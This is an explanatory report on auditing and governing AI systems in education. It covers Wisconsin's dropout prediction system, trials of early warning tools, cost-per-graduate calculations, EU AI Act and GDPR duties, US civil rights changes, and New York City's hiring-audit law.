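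### Would a list of schools have done as well?

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained two models on about 160,000 students. One used all the available data, and the other used only facts about the school and district, such as the average maths score and local income. They tested both on another 40,000 students and looked at the 11% whom each model ranked as most at risk. In the full model's group, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% in the simpler model's group.

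The full model was better at finding future dropouts, but the researchers argue that using it would not make the help more effective. Suppose help raises a student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, unless the student is already almost certain to graduate. Few students on either list are that certain to graduate, so helping the 4,400 students on either one would produce about 220 more graduates.

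The argument assumes that help benefits the students on both lists equally, which nobody has tested. Students on the school-based list had better attendance and test scores, so they may be closer to graduating and easier to help. But help might instead do the most for the students who are struggling most, and the full model identifies more of them.

A school-based list also cannot help a counsellor choose among 300 ninth graders at one school, because they all have the same score. It can help a state decide where to send money or extra staff. It would also miss struggling students at strong schools, though Perdomo and colleagues expect counsellors there to have more time for them.

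The approach works in Wisconsin because poverty and dropout are concentrated there. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues think the result may hold in similar states such as Minnesota or Illinois, but caution against applying it to places with a very different make-up, such as New York City.

According to The Markup, Wisconsin's education department asked for $20 million in 2011 to fund struggling districts directly. The governor cut the money from the budget, and the department turned to prediction instead. Mia Townsend, a Black student at a high school near Milwaukee, reached a view similar to the researchers' from her own experience. She wanted the state to improve schools like the ones she had attended in the north of the city instead of labelling the children in them.

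Predictions about schools need the same scrutiny as predictions about students. In *Supporting Schools Before Students Are at Risk*, Evan, Szendey and Wynveen (2025) used data on more than 1,500 Colorado schools to predict which would need state intervention the following year. They report 89% accuracy for high schools and 80% for elementary and middle schools. They write in a heading that early warning systems work, but they tested only the predictions, not whether acting on them helped any school.

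The predictions may not add much either. Of the schools that needed intervention, 90% had already been identified more than once in the previous five years, compared with 26% of stable schools. A rule that flagged every school identified more than once would therefore catch 90% of the schools in need, with a false alarm rate of 26%. The model for elementary and middle schools had a false alarm rate of 22%.

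### How Wisconsin switched it off

When The Markup first asked the department about DEWS, a spokesperson, Abigail Swetz, denied that the analysis was racist and called it "math that reflects our systems". After the reporters sent her their findings and more questions, she replied that they had misunderstood how DEWS worked, but did not explain what they had misunderstood.

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023. In its letter to districts, the department described the withdrawal as a pause to explore tools that would meet the current needs of staff and students, and did not mention race or accuracy. According to the department's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, the scores were still unavailable in August 2026 and the department was still evaluating the system's future.

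The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Wisconsin's on-time graduation rates climb to record high* (2026) reports that graduation has since reached a record high, in 2024–25. The record is not evidence for or against DEWS. Students who graduated on time in 2025 were in eighth grade in 2020–21, when DEWS was still scoring them, and graduation rates also change for many other reasons.

### What happened in trials elsewhere

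A randomised trial avoids most of these problems because chance decides who gets the help. Mahajan reported a 22% rise in graduation at Georgia State University without a comparison group, but the university also took part in a randomised trial, described in *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 520 students who entered in 2016 got specially trained advisers, who combined software alerts with regular reviews of each student's degree plan. Another 517 students got ordinary advisers. After six years, the graduation rate was 7 percentage points higher among students with the specially trained advisers.

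Ten other universities ran the same trial, and none found a significant gain. Across all 11, with 10,946 students, the programme had no effect on degree completion after four years, according to Arnold Ventures' *Long-Term Follow-Up of a Randomized Controlled Trial of the Monitoring Advising Analytics*. Even if the programme did nothing anywhere, there would be about a one in four chance of at least one university showing a significant gain by luck. Georgia State's gain could therefore be luck, but the university also developed the programme and may have run it better, and its students' grades and credits rose too.

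The trial also cannot show how much the software contributed. Over four years, the advisers held 5,269 meetings with the 520 students, or about 145 for each additional graduate. Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two-thirds of the advisers' actions were plausibly tailored to the student using information the software did not have, such as money troubles. A university that bought the software without hiring the advisers should not expect the same result.

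World Bank's *Guatemala* (2025) describes a trial in about 4,000 schools. Some schools got a half-day training session and a manual on preventing dropout. Others also got a list of the sixth graders most at risk, and a third group got reminders as well. Comparing the first two groups shows what the list adds. Overall, the interventions reduced dropout only modestly in the short run, according to Dee, Gibbs and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in a Large-Scale Dropout-Prevention Experiment*.

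Cheap warnings have done no better. *Keeping an Eye on Students* (Berens, Henao and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which a German university emailed students whom a model had flagged as likely to drop out. The emails had no significant effect on average, and dropout rose slightly in the more structured degree programmes. Some previously active students took fewer exams and got slightly better grades, but this finding is tentative because the team did not publicly commit to a plan beforehand and registered the trial almost six years after it ended (Berens, 2025, *FragSte*). *Early warning systems for more effective student counselling in higher education* (Plak, Cornelisz and colleagues) found that predictions at a Dutch university were accurate, but counselling based on them did not reduce dropout.

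More intensive help can also fail. Dee and colleagues studied a programme that gave participants a full-time professional case manager, tutoring and family support. The study covered 2,528 ninth graders in two poor US districts, who were selected with a simple checklist of six risk factors. The programme's effect on graduation was small and statistically insignificant. In one district, the estimated effect was large and positive for one year's students and negative for the next year's. Perdomo and colleagues conclude that schools mostly lack help that reliably works, and that finding the students who need help is not the hard part.

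There is even less evidence on newer AI tools for teaching. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (March 2026), Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues found 20 strong causal studies among 818 papers, and none of the 20 tested a tool for students in US schools. By November, Walker and colleagues had raised the total to 52, including five on students in US schools. They caution that even these should not be generalised to US schools as a whole.

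Two of the new studies show why an audit has to measure the outcome a school wants. In one, teachers received AI summaries of their students' work. The students started and finished more assignments, but their scores did not improve. In the other, giving teachers in Türkiye an AI tool reduced their students' motivation and confidence, and lowered test scores among the students of weaker teachers. A school that counted only the lesson materials teachers produced might have judged that tool a success.

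### What one more graduate costs

A system that helps can still be a poor use of money. An auditor can start with the minutes staff spend on each alert and the share of alerts that lead to action, both of which staff can log as they work. If a counsellor spends 18 minutes on each alert and acts on 60% of them, she spends half an hour reviewing alerts for every student she helps.

The next step is to divide the full cost by the number of extra successes:

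cost per additional success = (software + reviewing + help) ÷ (students flagged × gain)

In this invented example, a district's software flags 1,000 students, and staff time costs $50 an hour.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Yearly licence | $35,000 |
| Reviewing alerts | 1,000 students × 18 minutes = 300 hours | $15,000 |
| Help | 600 students × 5 hours = 3,000 hours | $150,000 |
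| Total | | $200,000 |

If the graduation rate of the flagged students rises by 5 points, 50 more students graduate, at a cost of $4,000 each. A vendor might advertise a figure of $700, which counts only the licence. If the rate rises by 1 point, each additional graduate costs $20,000. The gain has to be averaged over all 1,000 flagged students, including the 400 who got no help, because counsellors choose whom to help and those students may have been more likely to graduate anyway.

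The district should then do the same calculation for the best alternative. Suppose it drops the software and the reviewing, and spends the same $150,000 helping 600 students at its weakest schools. If this also produces 50 more graduates, at $3,000 each, the software adds nothing. If it produces only 40, the software accounts for the other ten, at $5,000 each, and the district can ask whether it has a better use for that $50,000.

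### Deciding in advance when to stop

Targets set before launch help only if the institution keeps to them. Curtin University in Australia changed its targets midway through a trial of support for struggling business students. Ho, Carson and colleagues (2026), in *Post-trial review report*, explain that late and unreliable data disrupted the first semester. One original target was to cut missed assignments by 5%, but the revised target was to reduce them by an unspecified amount.

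In the second semester the university flagged 901 of 1,800 students and divided them into four groups with different levels of support. Pass rates did not rise significantly, but the trial had little chance of detecting a modest improvement. With about 225 students in each group and 11% of the control group failing, the trial would have had an 80% chance of a significant result only if support cut failures to about 4%.

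Auditors also need to choose the outcome carefully. One of the team's original aims was for more struggling students to withdraw early. Withdrawing in time saves a student the fees, but it also lowers the failure rate without anyone having learned more. Curtin would have to count withdrawals separately to know whether a lower failure rate came from withdrawals or from better learning.

A plan written before launch should therefore settle:

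- the outcome, and the date on which the institution will measure it;
- the comparison group, and how many students it needs;
- the smallest gain that would justify the cost;
- the harms that would end the system early, such as staff using its labels to discipline students;
- the person who will decide, who should not be the one who chose the system.

Wisconsin could have run such a trial. The state had about 65,000 students in each grade, and DEWS labelled roughly 7,000 of them high risk. A trial needs about 1,250 students in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the graduation rate from 70% to 75%. Where schools had too few tutoring places for everyone with the label, the state could have assigned the places by lottery and enrolled enough students in a single year. It would have needed more students if it had drawn lots among schools instead. Because new ninth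 graders take four years to graduate, the trial would also have needed an earlier measure, such as credits earned by the end of ninth grade.

The plan also has to cover an unclear result, which is the most likely kind. Suppose the state had decided that a gain below 2 points was not worth the money, so it would keep the system if the whole confidence interval was above 2 and end it if the whole interval was below 2. The interval, from −2 to 12, meets neither condition. A sensible rule would allow one extension to collect more data, then end the system unless the evidence had improved. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to keep the system, which is fair when its labels may do harm and a list of schools costs very little. The extension should also cover a second year's students, because the results in Dee and colleagues' trial changed so much from one year to the next.

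An audit cannot show whether a system helps if the data arrive late or contain too many errors. Ho and colleagues recommend a pilot phase just to check that the data are accurate and fit for an evaluation. If they aren't, the institution should delay the launch until they are.

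## What does the law require?

The European Union's AI Act classifies certain uses of AI in education as high-risk and gives both vendors and institutions duties that apply before anything goes wrong. The United States has no general AI law, so most federal duties come from older laws on discrimination and privacy, which a school may not think about until someone complains.

### Which systems count as high-risk in the EU

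The AI Act lists four high-risk uses in education: deciding who gets into an institution, evaluating what students have learned, judging what level of education someone should receive, and watching for cheating during tests. They are considered high-risk because such systems can determine the course of a person's education and career, according to the European Commission's *Education and vocational training*. The same page gives examples of what the Act does and doesn't cover.

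| System | The Commission's view |
|---|---|
| Grades work that counts towards a final result | High-risk |
| Reports on students' progress, which teachers use when they set grades | High-risk |
| Recommends a beginner, intermediate or advanced class | High-risk |
| Watches students through a webcam during an exam | High-risk |
| Corrects a student's grammar in an app she chose herself, with no certificate | Not covered |
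| Checks homework for plagiarism | Not covered |
| Watches corridors for bullying | Not covered here, but high-risk if it identifies people remotely by their bodies or faces |
| Calculates a weighted average of existing grades | Exempt, as a narrow procedural task |
| Tells an invigilator whether behaviour she found suspicious looks like cheating | Exempt, as an improvement to finished human work |

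A system that falls under one of the four uses can still be exempt if it only does a narrow or preparatory task, improves work a person has already finished, or looks for patterns in past decisions. It loses the exemption if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate them.

The last example in the table is hard to defend. The invigilator hasn't finished her work, because she is still checking whether her suspicion is right. A report that describes the student's typing as "consistent with cheating" could easily settle the matter, and analysing how a particular student types looks a lot like profiling.

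The list also leaves out much of what schools use. A practice tutor like Eedi's would probably fall outside it as long as its conversations did not affect grades. The Commission gives no example of a system that predicts dropout. A vendor could argue that a score that only prompts a phone call from an adviser does not evaluate learning. That argument would be much weaker if the university used the same score to steer students into easier courses.

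### What applies now

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. A week earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and moved the date for education to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the change to delays in technical standards and national supervisory bodies, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Parliament passed the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

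The delay is understandable, since vendors cannot easily meet a standard that nobody has written. But students applying to start university in autumn 2027 will go through admissions without these protections. Some will wait longer, because the Act mostly exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

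Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions from biometric data, such as faces or voices, in schools and universities, except for medical or safety reasons. Mahajan lists emotion-reading software at Oxford, which is outside the EU, but a university in Paris or Munich could not use it to see whether students were bored.

Vendors must also design chat assistants so that students know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Institutions no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, but they must still take measures to support that knowledge. The European Parliament and Council argue that the old duty did not suit every organisation and especially burdened small ones. A school could perhaps meet the new duty with a webinar, which would do little to prepare a teacher to oversee a grading system.

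### What the vendor and the institution must do from December 2027

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the vendor to build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help the overseer stay aware of automation bias. Two people must generally confirm a match from facial recognition or a similar identification system before anyone acts on it.

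Under Article 26, the institution must follow the vendor's instructions and give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and, if the system appears to pose a serious risk, suspend its use and tell the vendor and the regulator. It must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. The institution must describe in writing how and how often it will use the system, whom the system could harm, who will oversee it and how people can complain. The requirement applies to public bodies and to private ones that provide public services, so it should cover most universities.

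These duties fairly well match two of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight, understanding and power. They do much less to address boredom or bad motives. "Support" could include enough time to do the job, but the Act sets no minimum. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW institute in Germany, told Andrews that too many people treat oversight as a cure-all (*EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*). The Act also does not meet Green's demand for evidence, because a university can appoint a trained overseer without ever finding out how many errors she catches.

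### A university that grades entrance essays

Suppose a university in the EU buys an AI system to mark entrance essays, and an admissions officer approves the marks. The system is high-risk even though the officer has the final say, because the Commission's classification includes systems whose recommendations could influence the decision. A tool that only translated applicants' certificates would be exempt.

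The table sets out the university's main duties. Data protection law, in the right-hand column, already applies.

| Phase | AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | Data protection law, now |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Check that the vendor has registered the grader; assess its effects on applicants' rights and notify the regulator | Establish a legal basis for using the essays; assess the risks to applicants |
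| Design | Name trained overseers who can change a mark; make sure the essays suit the grader's intended purpose | Decide how a person will take part in each decision; use no more data than necessary |
| Deployment | Tell applicants that AI helps to decide; monitor the marks; keep logs; stop if there is a serious risk | Explain any fully automated decision, and let applicants reach a person who can review it |
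| Evaluation | Explain the grader's role to a rejected applicant who asks; update the rights assessment if the facts change | Delete data that is no longer needed; review the risks if they change |

The six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for a proper evaluation. If the grader marks essays in March and students start in October, the university won't have their first-year results until the following summer, about 16 months after the marking. By then it may have deleted the records it needs to check whether the marks predicted those results. The university should decide at the start to keep the logs longer for this purpose and limit who can see them.

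The university could also meet every duty in the middle column with a grader that was no better than its old method. The vendor has to state how accurate the system is, but nobody has to show that it helps the university admit better-suited students.

Breaking the high-risk rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. Each country decides how far its public bodies can be fined, so a public university may face a smaller fine than its vendor.

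### When is a decision automated?

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Rejection by a university would normally have such an effect. There are three exceptions: a law authorises the decision, the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, or the person has explicitly consented. Consent is a weak basis for automated decisions on entrance essays, because an applicant who cannot refuse has not consented freely. When the contract or consent exception applies, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

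Under European regulators' guidance, a university can't avoid Article 22 just by having someone click "approve". The person must be meaningfully involved, with the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If she routinely applies the machine's result without influencing it, the decision is still automated.

The admissions officer would need 100 hours to read 3,000 essays at two minutes each. If the university gives her 20 hours, she has 24 seconds per essay, which is too little time to read it. She could spend more time on borderline applicants, but the others would in effect get an automated decision issued in her name.

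In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled on the scores that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, produces to predict how likely people are to repay a loan. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA had argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. A vendor that scores applicants for a university could be in the same position if the university almost always follows its scores, so records of how often the university follows them could matter as legal evidence.

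No court decided whether England's 2020 grades were automated decisions. In August 2020, the UK's data protection regulator reported Ofqual's position that no automated decision-making took place, because teachers and exam board officers were involved. Teachers supplied the rankings, but Amina's teacher, in the hypothetical biology class, could not have changed her calculated A to an A* before results day. Ofqual's position looks weak because supplying data at the start is not the same as reviewing the result.

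The UK has since relaxed its rule. A 2025 law allows solely automated decisions in most significant cases, as long as the people affected can challenge them and have a human intervene. The limits are tighter when a decision uses sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health. The law defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, so rubber-stamping should not count as human involvement in the UK either.

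Regulators can also enforce other parts of data protection law without relying on the AI Act. In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined Bocconi University in Milan €200,000 over remote exam monitoring software, partly because the university had no valid legal basis for processing students' biometric data.

### The US repeal of July 2026

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, including those at nearly all public schools and most universities. For decades the Education Department's regulations also covered disparate impact, where a neutral-looking policy unintentionally puts one group at a disadvantage. If the department found such an effect, the institution had to show that the policy was necessary and that no less discriminatory alternative was available (Nixon Peabody, *Department of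 Education ends disparate impact enforcement under Title VI*, 2026).

On 24 July 2026 the department removed those provisions. It argues in *Rescinding Portions of the Department of Education Title VI Regulations* (2026) that the change returns the rules to the law's original meaning, avoids constitutional problems and lowers costs for schools. It also argues that disparate impact pushed schools to treat students by race so that the schools' numbers would look balanced.

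Sixty civil rights and education groups condemned the repeal. Catherine Lhamon, who held Richey's post under Presidents Obama and Biden, said enforcement could weaken because intentional discrimination is harder to prove (Walsh and Sawchuk, 2026, *Education Department Scraps Longstanding Discrimination Rules*). Ray Li of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund argued that the old rule worked even when the government rarely enforced it, because districts wrote their policies with it in mind. He also objected that the department had skipped the usual public comment period. The department relied on an exemption for rules about grants and contracts, and Nixon Peabody expects a court challenge.

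Both sides were thinking mainly of school discipline, where the administration's concern has some merit. A principal who looks only at totals by race might suspend one child but not another for the same act. The concern is weaker for software, because a district can remove an unnecessary proxy from a risk score and apply the new score to everyone, without treating any student differently because of race.

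The critics' point about intent is also stronger for software, because bias often comes from proxies that nobody chose for their effect on race. The DUO audit, for instance, found a large disparity but no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. Title VI would now probably not cover the same disparity at a US agency unless someone found evidence of intent. Under the old rule, the agency would have had to defend its criteria.

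Wisconsin's DEWS might be easier to challenge. It used race as an input, and treating students differently because of race can count as intentional discrimination whatever the motive. A vendor could remove race from such a model, leave in proxies that produce nearly the same disparity, and be legally safer.

The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals, including students, cannot bring disparate-impact claims under these regulations, so only the government could enforce them.

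### The withdrawal of the AI guidance

On 3 December 2026 the department withdrew 118 guidance documents, the oldest from 1979. Klein (2026), in *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools*, reports that these included the department's guidance on AI bias. The November 2024 guidance gave examples of AI uses that could lead to a civil rights investigation. In one, a school relied on AI-detection software and often wrongly accused students who were still learning English.

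The department called the 118 documents it withdrew "outdated, inconsistent or unnecessary". Education Secretary Linda McMahon wrote that the backlog burdened the public and used up the department's resources (Knott, 2026, *ED Rescinds "Outdated" Guidance Docs*). Under a 2025 order, agencies must scrap ten existing rules or guidance documents for each new one. One expert warned that the withdrawal will confuse schools (Modan, 2026, *Education Department rescinds 118 guidance documents*).

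The guidance created no legal duties, so withdrawing it did not make discriminatory AI lawful. But a small district without a civil rights lawyer has lost a free list of things to check. The disability examples are a particular loss because the laws behind them have not changed.

### What remains in federal law

Intentional racial discrimination is still illegal, as is discrimination based on sex or against students with disabilities. Schools must also make reasonable adjustments for students with disabilities. If exam monitoring software keeps flagging a student whose disability makes her look away from the screen, the university may have to let her take the exam another way. Job applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims, so districts that use AI to screen applicants for teaching jobs could face such claims.

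Special education law comes closest to a federal requirement for human judgement. A school may not use a single measure as the only basis for deciding that a child has a disability. A group of qualified professionals and the child's parent must make the decision, though they may consider an AI screening score.

Privacy law gives parents, and students once they turn 18 or enter college, the right to see education records and ask for corrections. A student can use this right to ask the school to fix a mark it recorded wrongly, but generally not to argue that an essay deserved a higher mark.

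The Constitution also requires public institutions to follow a fair procedure before they take away certain important interests, such as a tenured job. In 2017 a federal judge let Houston teachers take their school district to trial over performance scores produced by a vendor's secret algorithm. Neither the teachers nor the district could check whether the scores were right. The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores those teachers could not verify. A student facing expulsion because of an AI flag might make a similar argument, though courts usually give schools more freedom over academic judgements such as grades.

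Schools must still keep civil rights data and provide it to the department on request. Nixon Peabody advises that evidence of consistent, neutral criteria can be a school's best defence against a claim of intentional discrimination. A bias audit can produce that evidence, but schools need to take more care when acting on the results. Removing a useless proxy for race from the criteria applied to everyone is fairly safe, while setting a different cut-off for each racial group would probably prompt an investigation.

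### State rules

State civil rights laws can still cover unintended effects, and Nixon Peabody names California, New York, Illinois, Massachusetts and Rhode Island among the states where institutions have continuing obligations. State enforcement can also matter, as in a Denver case described in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to limit fixes for systemic racism in schools* (2026). Advocates alleged that Denver's schools were disproportionately removing Black boys with disabilities from class. The federal investigation opened in 2021 and stalled in 2025, but state authorities, who had received the same complaint, found violations and ordered new training.

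Laws written for AI are less consistent. Ohio required every school district to adopt an AI policy by July 2026, and Tennessee requires policies from its school boards and public universities. A district can satisfy such a requirement with a policy on students' use of chatbots for homework, without ever testing a system it has bought. Laws in California and Illinois keep a human instructor in charge of community college courses but do not require anyone to check an AI grader's marks.

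Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, was much closer to the EU's. It covered decisions about access to education and required yearly impact assessments, notice to the people affected, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed its start to 30 June 2026 so they could reconsider it. A college there should therefore work from the current text rather than summaries of the original.

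EducationCounsel's *E-Update for December 22, 2025* (2025) describes a federal order to draft legislation that would override state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The legislation would exempt child safety laws. That exemption might protect rules about companion chatbots in schools, but probably not rules about university admissions.

### The two approaches compared

| Must an institution... | EU | US federal law |
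|---|---|---|
| Assess possible harm before use? | Yes, under data protection law now if the risk is high, and under the AI Act from December 2027 | No general duty |
| Appoint trained overseers? | Yes for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | No |
| Let a person challenge an automated decision? | Usually, now | Only in some settings, such as special education |
| Justify an unintended racial disparity? | Yes, if a court or equality body takes up the case | No longer under the department's Title VI rules |
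| Show that the system helps students? | No direct duty | No general duty |
| Commission a regular independent audit? | No | No |

Under the AI Act, vendors of systems for high-risk uses in education check for themselves that their systems meet the requirements and sign a declaration. No outside body has to inspect the system first. Regulators can investigate later, and the vendor must repeat its check after a substantial change, but nothing requires a yearly independent audit. The institution also writes its own rights assessment.

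The July amendment makes such audits easier by extending the exception for using sensitive data in bias tests to institutions, but it doesn't require those tests. New York City bars employers from using software that screens job applicants unless it has had an independent bias audit in the past year. A university that wants the same protection for its entrance essays has to write the audit into the vendor's contract and pay for it.

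## What stops institutions from overseeing their AI systems well?

Most US school districts now have written guidelines on AI, but few have rules on how to check the systems they buy. The Consortium for School Networking's *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026), a survey of 607 district technology leaders, found that 79% of districts had AI guidelines, up from 57% a year earlier. The most common kind was an acceptable use policy, which tells teachers and students what they may do with a chatbot. Only 19% covered AI in their policy for adopting teaching materials and technology, the most natural place to say who tests a product and what happens if it fails. Twice as many districts (38%) already used AI to monitor students' safety.

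### Too few people with the right skills

In the same survey, 66% of districts had enough staff for core technical work such as running the network, but 58% had too few to support the technology used in teaching. A district may therefore be able to maintain its network but have no one who can check whether an AI grader marks fairly. 56% of districts required vendors to provide information about safety, and fewer asked for evidence behind a product's design.

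The shortage of training and time is worse in poor districts. In a survey by the research organisation RAND, reported by K-12 Dive, 67% of low-poverty districts had trained teachers on AI by autumn 2024, compared with 39% of high-poverty ones. Education Week (2025) reports that schools in poorer districts are also less likely to have time to try out AI tools and learn to use them well.

Universities have similar gaps. EDUCAUSE's *The Impact of AI on Work in Higher Education* surveyed 1,960 staff and faculty in autumn 2025. Although 94% had used AI for work in the past six months, only 54% knew of any policy or guidelines on such use. Poor communication probably isn't the whole explanation, since 38% of executive leaders didn't know of any either. Asked about the main challenges, 55% chose a lack of AI expertise, 46% a lack of time to learn new skills and 38% a lack of budget.

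Only 13% of respondents said their institution measured the return on its investment in AI tools for work, and most of that group did not know how. The survey covers AI that staff use in their own jobs, so it may miss some checks on systems that grade or advise students. Still, a university that doesn't know whether a tool benefits its own staff is unlikely to have audited the benefits of its early warning system.

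### How many hours a school would need

The time needed for review is easier to budget for once someone has worked it out. Suppose a school with 1,000 students uses an AI grader, an AI tutor and an early warning system for 36 weeks a year. Each student writes six AI-graded essays a year and has one conversation a week with the tutor. The school could adopt this schedule:

| Task | Assumptions | Hours a year |
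|---|---|---|
| Re-grade a random sample of essays | 150 in each of three terms, 6 minutes each | 45 |
| Check marks near a grade boundary | 10% of 6,000 essays, 4 minutes each | 40 |
| Read a random sample of tutor conversations | 20 a week, 5 minutes each | 60 |
| Review early warning alerts | 110 students twice a year, 18 minutes each | 66 |
| Meet to decide what to change | Three people, one hour, ten times | 30 |
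| Check yearly for bias and benefit | One analyst for a week | 40 |
| Total | | 281 |

This comes to just under eight hours a week. At $50 an hour, it costs roughly $14,000 a year, or $14 per student. Reading every essay and every conversation would take 3,600 hours, compared with 145 for the first three tasks in the table.

The minutes are guesses, so a school should time its own staff before it sets a budget. If a conversation takes ten minutes to read instead of five, the total rises to 341 hours. If 2% of marks are wrong, the essay sample has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong mark each term. Most essays would still go unread, so a school should not rely on this schedule for marks that decide a student's future.

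The school also has to reduce teachers' other work to make room for these hours. If it adds a day of reviewing to a full timetable, the reviewing will probably be the first task teachers skip. Paying them for the time makes them more likely to do the work, but it doesn't make the work interesting. The Saarland tutors found it tedious even with a manageable load.

### The pressure to remove the reviewer

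Schools often buy AI to save time, but human review uses up some of the time saved. In *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education*, a report on a 2025 workshop, Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues (2026) warn that pressure to cut costs may encourage institutions to automate fully at the expense of human decisions. In the Eedi trial, having a tutor approve every message left a saving of only about 14%, which makes the incentive to drop review clear. Nobody seems to have counted how often institutions automate fully for this reason.

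Checking only a sample of the AI's marks preserves much more of the time saved. In the school above, grading all 6,000 essays by hand would take 600 hours at six minutes each. The two checks on the AI's marks take 85 hours, so the school would still save 515 hours. It could include those 85 hours in the purchase plan, before anyone promises the budget office a saving of 600 hours.

Removing a reviewer is sometimes the right decision. Viberg and colleagues point out that if AI writes feedback, teachers could spend the time they save helping students use that feedback. This could be a better use of their time than approving comments that are nearly always fine. Schools could also use time saved outside teaching to review AI output. Merod (2026), in *District HR leaders*, reports that the school district in Fairfax County, Virginia, used AI to write a program that sorted more than 40,000 employee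 records. The district's head of human resources said this let staff focus on more strategic work.

### Who is allowed to stop the system?

More than one office usually has authority over an institution's AI policies. When EDUCAUSE asked who had authority over policies on AI at work, 59% named the institution's leadership, 53% the IT department, 38% an AI governance committee and 29% a data governance committee. Respondents could choose several answers and gave about two on average. Shared authority can work well if each office knows its role, but 36% also named insufficient governance as a challenge.

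In a typical dispute, a lecturer might find that an AI grader is too harsh on students who write in a second language. The IT department can switch the grader off but doesn't think judging essays is its job. The lawyers want to know what the contract says, and the governing board assumes that the dean is dealing with the problem. The grader stays in use in the meantime. Participants in Viberg and colleagues' workshop agreed that good oversight needs teaching, technical, subject and practical expertise. Needing so many kinds of expertise makes such delays more likely, unless one person can suspend the system while the others talk.

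Samira Sadeghi of the Confederation of School Trusts, which represents groups of state schools in England, argues in *AI is not primarily a tech issue. It's a governance one* (2026) that boards are responsible for making sure AI is safe and accountable, even though their members needn't be experts. A board could go further by naming one member to oversee this. That member could keep a list of the school's AI systems, recording who can stop each one and when it was last audited, and ask at every meeting which findings are still open. The role costs little, but there is no good evidence yet on whether it improves oversight. It would fail if the other members took it as a reason to stop asking questions.

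### What happened when New York City required audits

The most useful evidence on mandatory audits comes from Local Law 144, New York City's law on hiring software. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use a covered tool to post a summary of the tool's yearly independent bias audit.

The audit compares selection rates by sex and race. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. But the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although it could face a claim under other laws.

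For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students spent up to half an hour searching each of 391 employers' websites. The researchers confirmed only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that tell applicants about the tool. The other employers may not have broken the law, because each employer decides whether its tool is covered. The law applies only if the tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement, so two companies could use the same product and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

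Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, but employers with bad results had a good reason not to publish them, because an applicant's lawyer could use the numbers in court. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Some thought many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8.

By November 2024, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues had found 44 reports covering 116 audits (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public collection. Some employers or auditors had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the earlier results. When they allowed for applicants whose sex or race was missing from the data, Gerchick and colleagues also found that many tools could fall below the 0.8 threshold.

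### What the auditors could see

Auditors often struggled to get data. *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 people who worked with the New York law. The law puts duties on employers, but the vendors that build the tools often hold the data. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get what the audit needed. Others said non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers blocked access. The interviews can't show how common these problems are, but Holstege and colleagues also list restricted data access among the obstacles auditors frequently meet.

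*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the city's rules do not specify how an auditor gets access to the algorithm or what evidence to collect. One of the auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed said it would be easy to pick rows of data that gave excellent results. Another described a client that had no data on applicants' sex and assumed that half were men and half were women, which makes the audit close to worthless.

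Vendors sometimes gave auditors limited access through a database or a software connection that returned only the relevant records. This is a practical compromise for schools too, because it lets an auditor test for bias without seeing the vendor's code or every student's file. The contract should also let the auditor choose the sample.

### Findings that nobody has to act on

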